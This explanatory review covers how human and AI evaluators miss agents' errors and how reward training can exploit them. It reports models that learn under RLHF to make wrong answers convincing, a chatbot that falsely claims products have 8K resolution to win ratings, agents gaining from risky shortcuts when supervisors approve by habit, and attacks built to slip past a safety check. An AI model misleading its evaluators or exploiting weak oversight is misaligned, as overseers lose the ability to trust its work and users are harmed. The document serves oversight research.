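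Calling the agent dishonest assumes that it is robustly capable, which is a strong assumption. An agent that had learned to give the best answers only under training conditions might have no accurate model of what happened. When the log shows nothing, it might conclude, as the evaluator does, that the assistant stopped. Its answer would then be false but honest. A less capable agent can therefore earn the same reward without being dishonest, though the human is no better informed.

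Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. Real questions may be harder to match to a variable. If the human asks whether the system is "working", the agent may have no variable for that word, and it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues further assume that the evaluator correctly understands how the world works and makes mistakes only because of missing information, which they call overly optimistic.

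Theorem 5.2 shows that training the agent only on questions that the evaluator is sure to get right doesn't guarantee honesty. This restriction is a natural response to Theorem 5.1, and in the installation example, the developers could apply it by examining the computer after every training run. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator would both give perfect answers throughout training, and would differ only later, when a failure escaped the examination. If the training method favours neither of two agents that perform equally well in training, it may produce either one. The maze walker posed the same problem, since the observed behaviour fitted more than one explanation.

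The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title may suggest, because it shows only that the method may produce an evaluation simulator and gives no probability. A developer with good reason to think that training favours honest agents, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn than predicting an evaluator's mistakes, would not be indifferent in the relevant sense. But that reason would have to come from something other than the agent's answers in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods, which examine the internal workings of an AI system, as one source of feedback. If developers could see in the agent's internal activity that it represents the installation as having failed, they could penalise the answer "it stopped" even when the log doesn't show the failure.

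## People judging language models and agents in use

Friedl and colleagues' theorems describe an ideally capable agent whose evaluator makes predictable mistakes. No language model is that capable, and the people who judge one may get better or worse at it over time. Most of the calculations so far treat the miss rate as a fixed property of the human, but in an experiment with language models, it rose during training. In a study of people supervising a coding agent, it was higher late in a session than early in it.

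### Wrong answers that people accept more often

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a set problem. Several people working without a time limit had settled the correct answers to the questions, and a program counted as correct if it passed all its tests (34 on average).

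The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python well. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other was trained on choices between two chatbots' replies made by visitors to a public website. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This was close to how the students checked programs themselves.

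| Task and reward | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | All judgements wrong, before | All judgements wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers hardly became more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than choosing between two answers at random. Their effort did not drop after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

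When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Wen and colleagues also tried interpretability, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as an extra source of feedback. A program that reads a model's internal activity had detected deliberately planted faults almost perfectly in an earlier model, but it did little better than guessing on this one.

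The models were small even for 2024, and three minutes is not long enough to read 5,000 tokens, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models or more patient evaluators. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, later found a similar pattern when they trained chatbots to advise shoppers, using ratings given at the end of each conversation. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to the shopper fell below zero. However, a larger language model stood in for the shoppers during training, so the study does not replicate the result with human judges.

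### A rising miss rate without worse judges

A miss rate can also rise because training removes mostly obvious errors, even if people judge as well as before. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and people miss 10 per cent of the obvious ones and 80 per cent of the subtle ones, or 45 in total. If training removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, 55 errors remain and people miss about 40 of them. The miss rate has risen from 45 to 74 per cent, although people miss fewer errors.

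This does not explain the results of Wen and colleagues. They calculated the miss rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, and the overall number of wrong answers hardly fell. Training had mostly replaced errors that people noticed with errors they missed.

The difference affects the bound of 48/p on the expected number of errors, where p is the chance that people notice an error. If training makes errors harder to notice, p will be lower afterwards than developers measured beforehand, so the bound will be higher.

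### Supervisors who mostly wait

When an agent spends an hour editing files and running commands, its supervisor waits for most of that hour and is left with a long record, whereas someone rating a chatbot has an answer to read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents in this way makes people worse at it.

The user of an agent has two jobs: getting the task done and checking how the agent does it. The agent keeps asking for permission, usually to do something harmless, and the user gets into the habit of saying yes. Software developers call this approval fatigue, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* applies the term to users of the company's coding agent. As the agent takes over more of the work, the user loses track of what it is doing and eventually loses some of the skill needed to check it. The more an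 automatic system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from older research on automation and from studies of people who rely too heavily on AI advice. Some of it concerns agents directly, including developers' reports that they feel distant from the code they have to review. They also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but call this initial evidence. None of these findings shows how often people who supervise agents miss errors.

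### How often supervisors notice

The largest measurement comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before running commands, and Anthropic was about to make an automatic check, called auto mode, the default instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

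Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. The share who missed it rose from about 83 per cent early in a session to about 95 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had none of their own code to lose, which may have made them careless. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached the fiftieth request may have been the ones who click fastest.

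Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and suggests that many approve by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect judge would approve at least as many if at least 97 per cent of requests were harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, which is more telling. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, perhaps because plans are easier to judge than commands, or because people have stronger opinions about plans.

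Reviewers of agents' finished code have also become more approving. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

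Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change. The researchers did not directly measure code quality, and all the main agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, the reviewers may have been right to approve more of it.

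Smaller studies looked at what people check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that uses a web browser. Person and agent together produced a wrong result in 16 of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. When people in these studies accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's approach to the task was reasonable.

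In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made an automatic check fail, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. People who supervised robots similarly tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. In both settings, supervisors seem to respond to visible signs of trouble, so they will miss errors without such signs.

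Closer attention would not always help users catch an agent's errors. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files, including 105 in which user review played a part. In 80 of those, the agent acted without asking for approval because the user had chosen to allow everything. In 31, the approval prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine but does not show the user what the script contains.

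*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers on how much autonomy they gave agents in various activities and how often they approved various actions without close review. In 48 of 77 combinations of activity and action, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved the action without close review more often, though the correlations were modest, between 0.16 and 0.43. Developers who reviewed code carefully did not, in general, examine the agent's actions more carefully.

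Approving fewer individual steps does not necessarily mean supervising less, however. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes usage data showing that experienced users let the agent run without approving each step but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. The Decoder, reporting on the same data, considered the increase in interruptions small. Interrupting also requires knowing when to look. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of the eight participants were unsure when to look even when they could take control of the agent's screen at any time.

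### Approvals that return as training data

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervisors' inattention could also affect the agents themselves. Developers often evaluate deployed agents by how frequently users disapprove, and tired supervisors approve quickly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make it even easier for the next supervisor to approve without thinking.

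They call this a potential feedback loop. The loop as a whole is conjecture, but they cite evidence for parts of it. Users prefer chatbots that flatter them, and have given good ratings to conversations in which their own beliefs or actions drifted away from reality. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports another part, since training on flawed approval made people more likely to accept wrong answers even though they were trying as hard as before. But evaluating agents by users' reactions is not the same as training on those reactions, and any effect on the supervisor's attention over several rounds of training would have to be measured separately.

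A simple calculation shows how inattention would weaken the training signal. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 when the human approves and 0 when the human objects. Let m be the miss rate, as before, and f the probability of a false alarm when the agent's behaviour is acceptable. An error then earns m on average and an acceptable action earns 1 − f, so by avoiding an error the agent gains

D = 1 − f − m

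With a perfect judge, D is 1. Suppose instead that people refuse 3 per cent of harmless commands. If they miss 83 per cent of dangerous ones, as the testers did early in a session, D is 0.14. At the testers' later miss rate of 95 per cent, it is 0.02. The 3 per cent is the share of all requests that real users refuse, so these values of D are only rough illustrations. With D at 0.02, an agent that could raise its approval rate by three percentage points through a risky short cut would have a reason to take it.

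A similar loop can arise without retraining. Some permission systems use a person's past approvals to predict what that person would allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or the need to keep moving. A system that treats such approvals as preferences will ask for permission less often, and the person will have fewer chances to notice an error.

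Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, occasionally planting known errors in an agent's work. A supervisor who misses them can take a break or hand over to a colleague. The researchers warn that employers could misuse such tests to monitor staff. Planted errors also provide an estimate of how often supervisors miss errors.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the developers know m and f, they can correct the reward. Let r* be 1 if the agent's work is acceptable and 0 if it is an error, and let r be 1 if the judge approves and 0 otherwise. The judge approves acceptable work with probability 1 − f and errors with probability m, so

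average of r = m + (1 − f − m) · r*

Solving for r* gives the corrected reward:

r̂ = (r − m) / (1 − f − m)

Suppose the judge misses 30 per cent of errors and objects to 10 per cent of acceptable work. The denominator is 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, so an approval counts as 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 and an objection as −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. On average, acceptable work then scores 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 and an error scores 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, the same as under a perfect judge.

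The formula fails when m + f is 1, because the judge then approves errors as often as acceptable work, so approval is uninformative and the denominator is zero. When the denominator is small, the corrected rewards are very noisy. If m is 0.95 and f is 0.03, an approval counts as 2.5 and an objection as −47.5. The learner would then need about 12,000 judgements to estimate the average reward of an error with a standard error of about 0.1, compared with about 60 in the previous example.

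If m and f are the same for everything the agent does, the correction does not change which policy is best. It only scales and shifts the rewards, so a policy with more acceptable results has the higher average reward with or without it. The correction can change which policy is best when the error rates differ between situations.

Suppose a car can park in plain view, where it parks acceptably 80 per cent of the time and the human misses one error in ten. It can also park behind a wall, where it always boxes in a neighbour and the human misses nine errors in ten. The human raises no false alarms. The table shows the average rewards.

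| Reward | Plain view | Behind the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected approval | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Corrected with one miss rate of 50% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Corrected with a separate miss rate for each place | 0.80 | 0 |

Only the last version trains the car to park where people can see it. Someone has to know that people miss more errors behind walls, and the method fails if people miss every error there, because the denominator is then zero.

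Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied this formula to a judge that is an AI model. Their agent operates a computer by clicking and typing. When it has finished, a model that can interpret images decides from the instruction and the final screen whether the agent completed the task. The researchers estimated m and f for each operating system by comparing some of the judge's verdicts with correct labels, and they trained the agent on separate tasks.

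| Success rate | Before training | Uncorrected reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS tasks | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows tasks | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| Linux tasks | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

These figures are for agents trained on one operating system each. The correction used one pair of error rates per system, so it should not have changed which policy was best within that system. The gains may come from the new scale of the rewards, for instance because failures now count as negative. Sumyk and Kosovan note that such a change makes no difference to this kind of training on average but can affect it in practice.

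They also warn that the error rates may change as the agent improves, because it reaches different screens and the judge may make different mistakes on them. The programming result of Wen and colleagues gives an idea of how large the effect could be. If developers had measured a miss rate of 29.6 per cent before training and assumed 10 per cent false alarms, the corrected reward for a wrong program would have averaged 0 at first. After training had raised the miss rate to 47.9 per cent, the same formula would have given wrong programs an average reward of 0.30.

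Developers could measure the rates again during training. About 400 errors are enough to estimate a miss rate to within five percentage points, but identifying those errors reliably takes experts with plenty of time or, for programs, thorough tests.

### Help from machine reviewers

Developers can try to help people make fewer mistakes, instead of correcting for the mistakes afterwards. One method is to show the evaluator a language model's critique of the work, listing possible faults. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained such critics for computer code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

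Whether catching more errors justifies extra false alarms depends on the learner. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain errors. An unaided evaluator objects to 5 of these and to 2 of the 90 good programs. With a critic, the evaluator objects to 8 faulty programs and 9 good ones. More than half the objections are now wrong, but D has risen from 0.48 to 0.70, so a learner that averages approvals gets a clearer signal. The 2017 algorithm might do worse because it treats every objection as proof of an error.

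Wen and colleagues point out that most researchers had not tested such assistance on subtle errors that mislead people. Assistance can also give people false confidence. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their judgements were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

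A machine can also take over the review. In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89 per cent) and did equally well late in a session. Adding the human reviewers would have helped very little, because people refused only 6 (5 per cent) of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a second reviewer may protect less than the separate miss rates suggest.

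Every planted command was dangerous, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. In a more difficult test that Anthropic reports, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the check. The check missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after improvements. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Asking again when the consequences are visible

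People could also judge an agent's work later, when they know how it turned out. In the study by Liang and colleagues, a chatbot advises a customer who cannot see all the details of three products and who may, for example, need a television with 8K resolution. The customer's true benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

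If none of the televisions has 8K resolution, a customer who gets honest advice buys nothing and has a benefit of 0. A chatbot that claims one of them does may earn a better rating at the end of the conversation, but the customer's benefit is −1. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues therefore had the simulated customer make a decision and learn its outcome before giving feedback. Making real people live with bad purchases would be costly and ethically doubtful, so they used a language model to simulate the outcomes as well. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot's reply affects it only through the customer's decision, so describing a product too generously does not make the simulated purchase turn out better.

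The researchers then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Each participant rated the service right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
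| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer either one. Their later ratings differ greatly.

Buyers found out whether they had made a mistake, but people who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot wrongly talks a customer out of a suitable product, the customer loses a possible benefit of up to 1 and never learns of it. Judging later therefore works better for bad purchases than for missed opportunities. It also works better when the outcome appears soon. A shopper can check a television's resolution the day it arrives. But someone whose agent claimed a false tax deduction hears nothing for three years, and by then the agent may have filed two more returns the same way.
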